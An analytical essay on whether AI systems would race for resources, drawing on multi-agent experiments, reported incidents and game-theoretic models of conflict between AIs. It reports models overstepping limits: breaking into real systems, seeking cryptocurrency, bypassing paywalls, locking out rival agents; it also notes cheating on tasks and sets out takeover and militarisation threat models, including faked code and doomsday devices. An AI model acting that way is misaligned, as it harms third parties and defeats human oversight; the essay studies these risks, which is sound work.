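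Ezaki and colleagues studied groups that left resources unused. Sixteen agents each had one job to complete on either of two simulated servers, A and B. In one test, nine jobs remained for the final round, when A could take six and B two. An out-of-date report still listed A as unavailable, but the agents had just seen evidence that it was working again. In all 24 Claude Haiku 5.5 trials where the instructions also explained how A might recover, all nine agents chose A, so only six jobs finished and B went unused.

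Choosing A was a mistake even for a selfish agent, because each agent there had a six-in-nine chance of success, while any one that switched to B alone would have been certain to succeed. They all chose A because they had received the same information and responded to it in the same way. All five models in the study left some capacity unused. When the researchers gave each agent a different number, without explaining its purpose, agents based on two of the models spread out more and finished more jobs.

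Agents that behave alike can also overload a resource. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they built programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Critch's story has a similar outcome on a much larger scale, where a group exhausts a shared resource although no member is trying to.

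In another experiment, Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to one server and told each to rewrite the same program in a different language. None of them knew about the others at first, and they soon treated each other's changes as deliberate obstruction. They stopped each other's programs and disabled each other's accounts. In many runs, one agent ended the conflict by removing the others' access, which left it in sole control of the server.

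Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times for each model. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or never settled. With the more capable Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of these one agent locked the others out before reversing the lockout.

The experiment gives the fourth premise some support, because an agent doing routine programming would have had no reason to shut anyone out if it had been alone. But the researchers chose three tasks that couldn't all succeed. The results for Mythos 5 also suggest that greater capability can make agents both quicker to use force and better at making peace.

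### Incidents on real systems

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic analysed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All four happened during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the environment and left it connected. Claude had a bounded goal, to retrieve one piece of secret information, but each run still lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

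The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. One step of its plan required a paid service, so it looked for a way to pay, including with cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free substitute and continued. It sought money because the next step required it, just as GLM-5.1 took credits because its budget was short.

Anthropic found no evidence in any of the four cases that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. By its account, the models took their tasks much too far but didn't gather resources for later use. However, an agent that expects its work to end with the exercise has little reason to stockpile resources, so the incidents are weak evidence of whether it would do so in a longer-lasting role.

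In July, Anthropic said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. After a closer study, it revised this explanation, concluding that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make the real-world setting clearer, the model's actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated replica, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

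One gap in Anthropic's earlier testing was that it had never combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. In the chess games and the office tasks, too, models were more likely to cheat when they couldn't succeed legitimately or had been told they couldn't. These results suggest another way, beyond those in the last section, that an agent with a bounded goal might come to need more resources. A bounded goal limits what an agent will take only if the agent can reach the goal by acceptable means or is willing to give up.

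A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data that normally required payment or special access. Getting paid data for free is resource acquisition on a small scale. Anthropic said the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the earlier incidents.

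### From these systems to more capable ones

The evidence gives some support to the second premise. Present systems usually don't take resources without permission, but they sometimes do, and more often when their task depends on it. The rate varies greatly from one model to another.

There is much less evidence about the third premise, that the pursuit of resources won't stop at a modest level. To test it, researchers could let an agent finish its task, leave cheap computing power within reach and see whether it took any more. The agent would need a role that lasted for months, or extra computers would be of no use to it. Researchers would also have to repeat the test on agents with very different final goals, because convergence is a claim about many goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were short and that their results don't by themselves confirm the thesis.

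It is also hard to infer from the restraint of present systems how stronger ones would behave. If training has given these models decent goals, we would expect them to leave other people's resources alone. But Bostrom and Shulman would expect much the same of a weak agent with bad goals, because it couldn't make good use of what it took and would probably get caught. The two explanations predict different behaviour only once a system is strong enough to take resources and get away with it. The lower rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are mildly encouraging, since they suggest newer models needn't behave worse. But those rates come from simulations, and Anthropic is cautious about how far they apply to the real world.

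*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers, who work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They also thought Anthropic's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

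Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions.

If the risk is low mainly because models have limited capabilities, that reassurance weakens as models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considered the danger that AI systems will speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

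## How a race for resources could remove restraint

A system with no rivals can leave resources unused without losing them to another system. It can take a century to dig a mine, or never dig it. The fourth premise is that AI systems will have comparable rivals, and that rivalry will weaken their restraint. The premise could fail if one system gets so far ahead that it has no rivals, or if the rivals stay restrained despite competing.

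### One winner or many

Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that one system could well pull far ahead. In his account, an AI improves faster when more skilled effort goes into improving it, and more slowly when further improvements are hard to find. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of one chapter, he expected the effort to grow quickly because past a "crossover" point the AI itself does most of the work, and gets better at it as it becomes smarter. He also expected improvements to become easier. He concluded that a fast or medium-speed takeoff was likely, though the summary's author wasn't convinced. According to a 2020 summary of the book's fifth chapter, the leader might then need a head start of only a few months to stop every other project and establish a singleton.

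In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that one project might win even if progress were gradual, but later wrote that the argument contained a big mistake.

Millidge (2026) leans weakly the other way in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, a self-described highly speculative essay. Its main argument is that a small lead becomes decisive only if the leader's capabilities double in much less time than its closest competitor needs to catch up. A leader that is three months ahead has a lead of 13 doublings, or a factor of about 8,000, if capabilities double every week, but a factor of only 1.4 if they double every six months.

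Early writers expected doublings to take seconds or hours because they pictured an AI thinking at the speed of a computer processor, which performs billions of operations a second. Millidge points out that today's language models produce at most a few thousand tokens a second, and that training a successor takes about three to six months. Obtaining chips and electricity takes months or years. Returns to extra effort also seem to shrink, since developers have to double their training resources for each equal reduction in a model's errors.

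Some of this may soon be out of date. Millidge accepts that an AI might learn new skills as it works, without another training run. AI systems may also speed up AI research, the danger METR considered in its second review. But faster research helps every developer with a similar model, so it would produce a single winner only if one developer's lead were long compared with the new doubling time.

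A leader that can't win outright also risks its rivals uniting against it. Millidge compares the situation to strategy games such as Civilization, where a large empire tends to grow even larger. Human players anticipate this and team up against the leader. A system with 30% of the world's industry might overpower any one of four rivals with 17.5% each, but any two of them together would have 35%.

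Neither case settles the matter. Several companies now have models of similar strength, which supports Millidge's view for now, but Bostrom's argument is about what happens after the crossover. If multiple systems coexist, Millidge notes that there could be a handful, which game theory can describe, or a vast population, which calls for economics and evolutionary theory. Rivalry can wear down restraint in both situations, but in different ways.

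### A race that nobody wants

Imagine that systems A and B can both mine the same unclaimed stretch of seabed. If they both work slowly, it yields ore worth 100, which they share equally. A system that rushes gets more of the ore, but it spends part of the value on extra machines and spoils some of the deposit. With made-up numbers, the results might look like this:

| | B holds back | B rushes |
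|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 10, B gets 70 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 70, B gets 10 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

A does better by rushing, whatever B does. It gets 70 rather than 50 if B holds back, and 30 rather than 10 if B rushes. The same is true for B, so they both rush and end up with 30 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had held back. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma from Axelrod's tournaments, applied to a commons.

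A system on its own would have no reason to rush here, since it would get all the ore either way. Competing systems could still race even if they cared about the seabed. If each valued an undamaged seabed at 15, and any rush damaged it, holding back together would be worth 65 to each, which is still less than the 70 from rushing alone.

If both systems value an intact seabed at 25, holding back together is worth 75 to each, so a system that trusts its rival to hold back will do the same. But a system that expects its rival to rush can expect 30 from rushing and only 10 from holding back. Two systems that would both rather spare the seabed could wreck it because neither trusts the other.

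A penalty can end the race. If rushing brought a fine of 25, a system would get 45 by rushing against a slow rival and 5 against a fast one, so it would do better to hold back in both cases. The threat of retaliation could have the same effect if the two systems expected to compete for many other deposits.

Anthropic's queue-managing agents seem to have entered a small race of this kind. But groups of agents can also fail by not acting, as they often did in *Worse Together*.

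### Growth without a decision to race

Selection can also remove restraint, even if no system decides to race. This requires that systems grow at different rates, that the differences last, and that each system keeps what it gains. The fastest growers then end up with most of the resources.

How much restraint a system can afford depends on whether it pays for it once or continuously. Consider two systems that start with equal resources and double them every year. One of them pauses for a month at the beginning, say to move wildlife off its building sites. From then on it has 2^(−1/12), or about 94%, of what its rival has. Its share of the total is

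0.944 / (1 + 0.944) ≈ 48.6%

and it stays there for as long as both keep doubling. Even a pause of a whole year would leave it with a third.

Now say that it doesn't pause, but accepts a growth rate 5% lower for good, perhaps because it always builds around forests. It completes 0.95 doublings a year while its rival completes one. After *t* years its share is

1 / (1 + 2^(0.05t))

The careful system's share is about 41% after 10 years, 15% after 50 and 3% after 100. It still grows, and after ten years it has over 700 times what it started with, but its rival has over 1,000 times its own starting amount and the gap keeps widening. A system can survive a one-off loss, but growing more slowly than its rival eventually reduces its share to almost nothing.

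On a finite planet, though, resources may run out before the less careful system holds almost all of them. Fifty annual doublings would multiply each system's holdings by about a quadrillion. If the two systems together started with a thousandth of all the resources within reach, those resources would run out after about ten years, and the careful system would still hold 41%. If they started with a millionth, the resources would run out after about 20 years, and the careful system would hold a third.

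The careful system's share of the forests might survive, but its rival would have stripped the other 59% or 67% by then.

Selection could be especially fast among software agents because they can copy themselves. *Superintelligence 17*, from the same reading group, summarises Bostrom's argument that if new AIs draw their resources from a common pool, their population will probably grow until resources limit it. A rule that an AI must provide for its copies from its own holdings, rather than from the common pool, would avoid this outcome.

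Trust could end the race over the seabed, since both systems would rather hold back. But trust wouldn't restrain a system that grows faster because it doesn't care about forests. To stop that system from taking over, someone has to slow it down or keep it out.

### Hanson's wildfire

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) modelled how selection might shape colonists spreading from star to star over a very long time. The colonists send out "seeds", spacecraft that land at an "oasis" such as a star system, use its resources to grow, and launch more seeds. Hanson assumed that nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever arrives first gets them. He thought such rights would be especially hard to enforce against craft travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light.

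The colonists may start out wanting different things, but after enough generations the front of the wave contains only those who advance at the highest speed they can sustain, because everyone else has fallen behind.

Hanson used this to work out how colonists at the front must behave. Let *N* be the number of seeds that a colony launches, and *A* the number it has to launch for one to survive the trip, on average. Each colony then produces

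G = N / A

new colonies. If *G* were above 1, colonies could launch a little sooner or aim a little farther, lose more seeds and still keep up their numbers. They would pull ahead, and the old front would no longer be the front. So at a stable front *G* equals 1, and a colony that launches a trillion seeds loses all but one of them.

It would also put a lot of resources into making its seeds tougher. If the danger is the same all along the route, a million seeds that are twice as tough can be worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones.

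Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists at the front take whatever supports rapid growth and ignore projects whose benefits come slowly, such as capturing most of a star's light. He was partly trying to explain why astronomers see so many unused resources and no aliens, since a wave of such colonists could have passed long ago. He acknowledged that slower waves might follow and use what the first had left.

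*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) describes the lives of colonists in such a wave a million years from now. They devote little to luxuries and neglect the long-term condition of each oasis. Hanson estimated at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of our descendants, which he thought would be very good for a forecast so far ahead.

He also identified a crucial era for preventing this, which begins when competing groups can first settle other stars. As long as the region around Earth is growing or innovating quickly, it can send richer and more advanced forces after anyone who breaks the rules. Once growth there slows, nobody can catch the fastest colonists.

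In the 1998 model, if seeds face a constant danger along the way, colonists at the front don't launch until growth at their own oasis starts to slow. To the extent that the first colonists behave the same way, they wouldn't leave the solar system in earnest until growth here had slowed. This suggests that competitors would build up their home system before leaving it, which gives the fifth premise some support.

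### How far the argument applies to one planet

Several of Hanson's assumptions don't fit Earth well. People and governments already claim nearly all the land, and a court can make a company give back what it has taken. A message crosses the planet in a fraction of a second, so rivals can watch each other and retaliate. "First come, first served" describes the high seas or space better than it describes farmland.

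Hanson also assumed that technology has stopped improving and is almost equally available to everyone, and that neighbouring oases gain little by working together. He noted that people far behind frontiers have recently competed well with people on them, because of economies of scale. A careful AI system with good factories and many trading partners might likewise outgrow a reckless one stripping a desert. While technology is changing quickly, a single invention could easily matter more than a 5% difference in growth.

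Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that selection needs a long period in which the same practices keep winning, and that rapid technological change keeps altering which practices win. Hanson's method similarly depends on enough generations, enough variety among colonists and enough stability in their behavior. If the Earth filled up in 20 years, selection would have much less opportunity to shape behavior than in a million-year race.

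In other ways the Earth is more exposed than Hanson's oases. His colonists rarely invade an occupied star system, because defending one takes far fewer resources than conquering it, but AI systems on Earth might seize each other's territory. They would also share a planet rather than live in isolated star systems, so smoke and heat from one AI system would reach everybody's land. A careful AI system could leave its forests uncut and still lose them to a neighbour's pollution. And slower users of resources wouldn't have to cross space to reach what the fastest users had left behind.

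Hanson's model is weak evidence that AI systems on Earth would evolve into reckless expanders. It is more useful for identifying what would have to go wrong for that to happen, starting with a lack of enforceable property rights.

### What restraint costs

In 2012 Shulman replied to Hanson that colonists who value something other than expansion need not lose the race, and Assadi credits him with the first argument of this kind. In Shulman's example, one civilisation wants to fill the universe with happy lives and another wants only to expand. The first can expand as fast as the second until it reaches the most distant galaxies, and only then start using its resources to create happy lives.

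In the meantime, its probes only have to carry some extra instructions, which Shulman estimated might slow them by a trillionth. After the expansionists had travelled 10 billion light years, its probes would be a hundredth of a light year behind.

This lasting disadvantage of a trillionth doesn't have time to build up, because the expansion of the universe puts all but a finite number of galaxies permanently out of reach. In an endless race, it would eventually be fatal. Shulman added that computers can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, so the colonists' goals should change far more slowly than genes do. In his own 2008 chapter, Hanson made a similar point about colonists who stay behind to develop an oasis. Selection at the front works only weakly against leaving them there.

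*Space races* (Sandberg, 2018) uses a different model from Hanson's and reaches a milder conclusion. Hanson's colonists make many short hops, which gives selection many generations to work on, while Sandberg's make a few very long ones. In the simplest case, two groups start from the same place at the same time and each can see what the other is doing. The group with more resources wins everything by sending the same probes to the same destinations slightly faster. But probes have a maximum speed, and once they reach it, extra resources add little. Sandberg found that the resources used for speed would be very small compared with those the colonists could reach.

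Even so, competitors in the model have a strong reason to take whatever is closest. In one example, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources sets off at once for a destination 200 light years away and arrives in 240 years. A poorer group that did the same would take 361 years, but it can arrive in 214 years and win if it first spends some time gathering the nearby resources that the richer group left behind.

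Shulman's reply offers a reason why distant resources might escape waste, but it doesn't extend to the planet where the race begins, because it relies on postponing restraint. While the race is on, his patient civilisation behaves just like its rival. Billions of years later it could build whatever it liked, but it couldn't easily bring back the species it had wiped out to get a faster start.

What might protect the Earth is a one-off cost, like the month's pause, after which the race goes on elsewhere. Sandberg's model shows how small such a cost could be. A probe that leaves *d* years late at speed *v*₂ overtakes one that left on time at a lower speed *v*₁ if

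L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

where *L* is the distance. For probes moving close to the speed of light over a billion light years, being about a billionth faster makes up for a delay of a year.

However, the rival must not be able to use that year to block the launch or take the launch site. Someone must also keep the Earth off limits after the careful system has gone, so the burden is again lasting rather than one-off.

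Sandberg thought settlers left to themselves could waste resources on a vast scale if they hadn't set good rules before they separated, because groups that are far enough apart can no longer enforce agreements.

### Firms that use up what people need

Critch's story of automated firms shows both mechanisms on Earth. There is selection, because firms that automate grow faster than those that don't, and there is a race, because owners who would rather go slowly feel they have to keep up.

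Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. A group of friends walking to a restaurant is an everyday example. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. They all arrive, even if different people lead at different times.

Critch tells the story in several versions to show that the details don't matter much. In one, software replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first. In a third, governments try harder to keep control and demand detailed reports on what the firms are doing. But some countries adopt looser rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to loosen their rules or lose influence.

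In every version, people eventually agree that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival. By then the firms' facilities are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs, so nobody can shut them down.

An obvious objection is that an AI that does what its firm's shareholders want would not use up the air they breathe. If food or oxygen ran short, it should work as hard to secure them as it does to build factories. On this view, the risk comes mainly from AIs with the wrong goals, and rivalry adds little to it.

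Critch has answered that systems follow their owners' wishes to varying degrees, and that competition makes them follow those wishes less closely. A board of directors that checks every important decision slows its firm down, so the board tells its AI to stop asking for approval, even though the AI may warn that it will then make more choices the board dislikes. Every board would prefer that all of them kept the checks, but a board that kept them alone would leave its firm slower than its rivals. In the table, dropping the checks counts as rushing.

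This explains how people might lose control of the firms better than it explains why the oxygen runs out. A shortage of food or clean water would hurt every shareholder and every government, and there would presumably be some warning. The outcome Critch describes could happen only if people had already lost the power to act on the warning and the firms no longer had any reason to.

Critch suggests two kinds of remedy and thinks both are probably necessary. Developers could give every system a strong aversion to pushing people aside. Governments and firms could also reduce the pressure to produce, so that a firm with scruples doesn't fall behind. Someone who thinks the objection succeeds will put most of their effort into how systems behave. But if nobody tries to reduce the pressure, even a well-behaved system could lose its market to a worse-behaved one.

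### Whether anyone could stop it

Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. The main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. But farming produced more food from the same land, so farmers were more numerous and tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. No one could have stopped this by deciding that foraging was a better life.

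According to Assadi, three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination without one, or a strong advantage for defenders. If you think such a future is inevitable without any of the three, you can work out a minimum probability for it by multiplying the chances that each will be absent, given that the ones before it are. With chances of 70%, 60% and 50%, for example, the result is

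0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21%

These numbers are only illustrative, and Assadi doesn't defend any particular estimate. Still, you would have to be very confident about at least one of the three to dismiss the possibility. But the argument depends heavily on the word "inevitable." Assadi admits that many practices today, such as strict limits on nuclear power, survive even though they seem to put countries at a disadvantage. Assadi replies that countries may lose the freedom to keep such practices once growth and technological change slow down.

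A world government or a singleton could forbid the methods that give reckless systems their advantage, which is why it matters so much whether there is one winner or many. But a singleton that doesn't care about forests would have no reason to protect them.

Coordination without a government has worked on a small scale. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of fishing licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. Each licensed fisher drew a spot by lot and then moved along one spot every day, so everyone took a turn at every spot. They watched each other and enforced the rules themselves. In effect, these rules changed the payoffs in the table so that fishers no longer gained by rushing.

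Many people expect advanced AI systems to be much better than humans at making promises others can trust, because they could show each other their code and alter themselves so that they had to keep them. Assadi is unconvinced because, if future systems resemble today's neural networks, their workings may be no clearer to them than our brains are to us.

People can also hide deception in ordinary code. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write harmless-looking software for inspecting nuclear weapons that would secretly give false results. The winning program could wrongly identify an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead, which would let a country get credit for dismantling a weapon it had kept. AI systems may be better than people at spotting such tricks, and also at inventing them.

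The last possibility is that defenders have such an advantage that they can ignore their competitors. Hunter-gatherers on some remote islands, perhaps including the Andamans, kept their way of life while farmers took over the continents, because farmers couldn't reach them by sea. A careful AI system could do the same if it could hold its territory against much stronger rivals. In the growth example, after 50 years it would have to hold out against a rival with nearly six times its resources.

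## Strongholds, war and agreement between AI systems

A careful AI system can survive alongside a faster-growing rival only if it holds something the rival can't take, and a reckless system needs the same protection. Either could lose everything at once if all its computers were in one building and ran on somebody else's electricity. So a system with rivals has reason to spread copies of itself over many sites, store fuel and spare parts, and generate its own power. Like Bostrom's perimeter defences, these strongholds would use land, metal and energy even if nobody attacked them.

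### When defence looks like a threat

Imagine system A runs on the public electricity grid, and system B could shut A down by cutting a few power lines. A then builds its own power station and moves its computers inside a mountain. A is now safer, but B has lost its easiest way to stop it. A could also now wreck the grid, which B still needs, and keep running.

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, describe an extreme version of this option. An AI whose rivals are hidden or scattered might find that causing a global catastrophe was the most effective way to get rid of them, provided it had an independent energy source and a safe location. A may have wanted its mountain only for protection, but B can't tell, because a system preparing an attack would build the same things. B therefore has reason to build a stronghold too.

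Political scientists use the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which what one side does to protect itself makes the other side less safe. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) accepts that this dilemma may well lead to arms races and competition for territory. But it argues that the dilemma doesn't explain war by itself, because two frightened rivals would still be better off if they could agree not to fight.

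An arms race between AI systems could still change the planet a lot without a war. If two systems each want 10% more guarded power stations than the other has, at least one will always want to build more.

### Militarisation as an instrumental goal

Turchin and Denkenberger argue that almost any ambitious AI would end up in this kind of contest, whatever its final goal. An AI whose goals cover the whole Earth will conflict with others who have different goals, so it will have reason to acquire the means to defeat them. Turchin and Denkenberger define militarisation broadly enough that a computer virus could count: it is creating the means to kill an opponent or change its will without negotiating, together with strategies for winning a struggle for global power.

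They list the opponents such an AI would probably face. Its owners can switch it off. Nation states hold most of the world's power, and a nuclear state would regard losing its weapons as an act of war, even if the AI disarmed it quietly. Other teams may be about to build AIs of their own. The first AI might try to stop them by erasing their hard drives or putting errors in their code, but if it failed, it would have to deal with those AIs as well. Even an AI that had defeated everyone might prepare for hypothetical enemies, such as a future rival or aliens.

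How destructive the struggle becomes depends on the gap in capability between the leading systems. A system far ahead might disarm everyone else with very little force. If several are close together, Turchin and Denkenberger expect them to invest more in destructive weapons and less in subtle ways of changing an opponent's will. A system that is short of time and only slightly more capable than people may also settle for a simple, brutal plan because it can't find a better one.

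In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger guess that about 100 teams could succeed at points spread evenly over two years, leaving about a week between one team and the next. That may be too short for the leader to win outright, and the second team might launch its AI early once it learned about the first. However, the calculation treats success as a single moment, while AI companies have so far improved their models in many smaller steps.

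Turchin and Denkenberger also quote a character in Stanisław Lem's 1959 novel *The Investigation*, who predicts that the American and Soviet arms race will end with a strategic computer on each side, and that each computer will first demand to be made bigger. If a computer then asked for more steel of a certain kind, a parliament that stopped to debate the request would give the other side the lead.

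An AI that militarizes may lose its original goal. Turchin and Denkenberger compare it to a civilian who puts on a uniform in wartime, and they worry that it might never take the uniform off. They think the Soviet Union lost its original goal this way, putting enormous resources into its military rather than the welfare of workers.

### How two well-meaning systems could fight

Two AIs that both wanted to do as much good for people as possible could still go to war if they disagreed about what is good, as Christian states did during the Reformation. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that if the AIs had identical goals, one could turn itself off. If their goals were merely compatible, the two could merge. But each would have to believe what the other said about its goals, and an AI could fake the source code it offered as proof. If either didn't trust the other, both would have to arm.

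An AI's concern for people could even put them in more danger, because another AI could blackmail it by threatening to kill them. The two AIs might also build doomsday devices with incompatible triggers, so that one device goes off if a particular one of them surrenders and the other device goes off if it doesn't.

Much of the harm might be unintended. People live close to many of the computers that an enemy would attack. Hiding copies of itself in many places would protect an AI by denying its enemy a precise target, but it would also spread the damage. Fighting can also harm places that aren't involved. For example, smoke from a nuclear war between two countries might cool the whole planet. Turchin and Denkenberger also include cyberwar and economic wars of attrition in their classification, but they think a physical war would be the most dangerous for humans because its indirect effects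 could reach the Earth's entire surface.

### Must an ambitious system seek domination?

The boldest claim in the militarisation argument is that an AI with far-reaching goals must try to take over the world. Turchin and Denkenberger regard takeover as the main way to stop all possible enemies. They add that an AI without this aim would probably affect events so little that we could ignore it.

An AI system that wants more resources may still have reason not to gamble for them. By Shulman's comparison of attack with cooperation, a paperclip maximiser that holds a tenth of the world's industry, and would lose it in a failed takeover, should attempt one only if its chance of success is above 10%.

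In *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) argues that the chance of one AI dominating its rivals may often be low, because building enough power to resist a rival usually takes less time than building enough to dominate it. The United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union, but its lead wasn't large enough to put it in charge. The leading AI might not even know about some of its competitors. Wu adds, much as Thorstad does, that an AI with several goals may have better options than seeking control.

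We also can't ignore AI systems that don't seek domination. Many countries have a large effect on trade, the climate and their neighbours without trying to rule the world. And AI systems that wanted only to keep what they had could unite against one that wanted everything, as players do in Millidge's strategy games.

Turchin and Denkenberger could reply that no defense protects an AI forever if someone elsewhere can build a stronger AI. A system that plans to exist for centuries would therefore want to monitor every large computer on Earth, which comes close to ruling the planet. Such a system does seem to need this monitoring, but it wouldn't necessarily have to do it alone. The peaceful alternatives they suggest include a jointly run "AI nanny" that prevents dangerous systems from appearing, and a large number of AIs that keep each other in check.

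The argument therefore supports the weaker conclusion that systems with rivals will want to defend themselves and know what the others are building. Both aims add to their demand for land and power, but the argument doesn't show that the systems will fight.

### The case for a deal

Wars destroy some of what the two sides are fighting over. Fearon's bargaining model starts from this fact. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses the model to examine conflict between AI and humanity, but it applies just as well to conflict between two AI systems.

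Suppose A and B are competing for a prize, such as all the minerals on the seabed. A has a 60% chance of winning a war, the winner takes everything, and fighting would cost each side the equivalent of 10% of the prize. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50% from war, and B can expect 40 − 10 = 30%. So A does better with any deal that gives it more than 50%, and B does better with any deal that leaves it more than 30%, which means A gets less than 70%. Every split that gives A between 50% and 70% is better for both of them than fighting. In general, if *p* is A's chance of winning, *c*_A and *c*_B are the two sides' costs, and *x* is A's share, they both prefer a deal when

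p − c_A < x < p + c_B

The range is 20 points wide because the two sides would lose a combined 20% of the prize by going to war. If they stay at peace, they can share what they would have lost, even if neither is kind and each wants everything.

The model assumes that the two sides can divide the prize and that neither likes gambling. Fearon thought both assumptions reasonable for states, but they might not hold for AI systems. Suppose A values a share of the seabed at the square of that share, so that half the seabed is worth only a quarter as much to it as the whole. War is still worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A, but a settlement would now have to give A about 71% of the seabed to match that, and B won't give up more than 70%. Such a goal would be rare among heads of state, but training might accidentally produce it in an AI system.

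Even with ordinary goals, two sides may fail to reach a deal that would be good for both. Fearon traced such failures to information that one side hides and promises that nobody can enforce. AI Safety Book, an online textbook, gives the same explanation for conflicts between AI agents.

### Hidden strength

Suppose A still puts its chance of winning at 60%, but B thinks its own chance is 70%. A won't accept less than 50% of the prize and B won't accept less than 60%, so no split can satisfy them both.

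They could solve this by comparing what they know, but each has a reason to lie. If a claim of strength would bring a better offer, weak systems would make it too, so nobody would believe it. Some facts also lose their value once the other side knows them. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake, because the Russians wouldn't have believed a boast about Japan's army, and revealing its plans would have made the plans less likely to work.

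Goldstein thinks people and AIs would be especially likely to misjudge each other. Nobody can tell from test scores who would win a war, AI systems may behave unexpectedly in new situations, and there are no earlier wars between AIs and people to learn from. Many people might also assume that machines could never be more than obedient tools, and so see no need to bargain.

Two AIs might avoid some of these mistakes, because they may well be better than states at drawing conclusions from shared evidence. They could compare huge amounts of it without national pride, and two copies of one model would each know a lot about how the other thinks. But AIs could be just as unwilling as states to share evidence. If one has found a flaw in the software that runs the other's power stations, it can't prove this without giving the other the chance to fix it.

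A side that can't prove its strength in words may do something expensive to prove it, such as mobilising an army. Fearon warned that such signals can raise the risk of war. They would give an AI system another reason to build more than it needed.

### Power that shifts

A deal can also fail when both sides know exactly how strong they are. Suppose there is a new prize of 100 every year for ten years, and a war in the first year would decide who gets all ten. A has a 60% chance of winning now, but B is building factories that will cut this to 20% after a year. In a war, each side would still lose an amount equal to 10% of whatever was at stake.

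Attacking at once is worth 500 to A, which is 50% of 1,000. If A waits, B might offer it the whole of the first year's prize, worth 100. After that, B could expect 70% from a war, so it would leave A at most 30%, or 270 over the other nine years. Waiting is worth at most 370 to A, so it attacks. Both would have preferred a deal that gave A 600 and B 400, since B can expect only 300 from an early war. B might sincerely offer this, but A knows that B will have no reason to keep its word once it is stronger.

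Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for much the same reason, to prevent a shift in power. Powell (2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining break down in several kinds of dispute. Goldstein cites research by Fearon suggesting that rational rivals may be able to keep the peace if power shifts gradually.

Agreement looks harder for AI systems than for states, because their power could shift more suddenly. A country's economy usually grows by a few per cent a year, but an AI could gain a great deal from one discovery or one new generation of chips. Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, but he notes that the two sides might not agree on a limit, because allowing even a small improvement would shift power slightly.

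Bargaining over resources often has the same problem. Powell gives the example of the Golan Heights, high ground that Israel captured from Syria in 1967 and that strengthens whoever holds it. A chip factory or a large power station is similar, since the side that gets it will be better able to demand the next one. The usefulness that makes AI systems want resources also makes those resources harder to divide peacefully.

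### The advantage of striking first

Fearon compares some rivals to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

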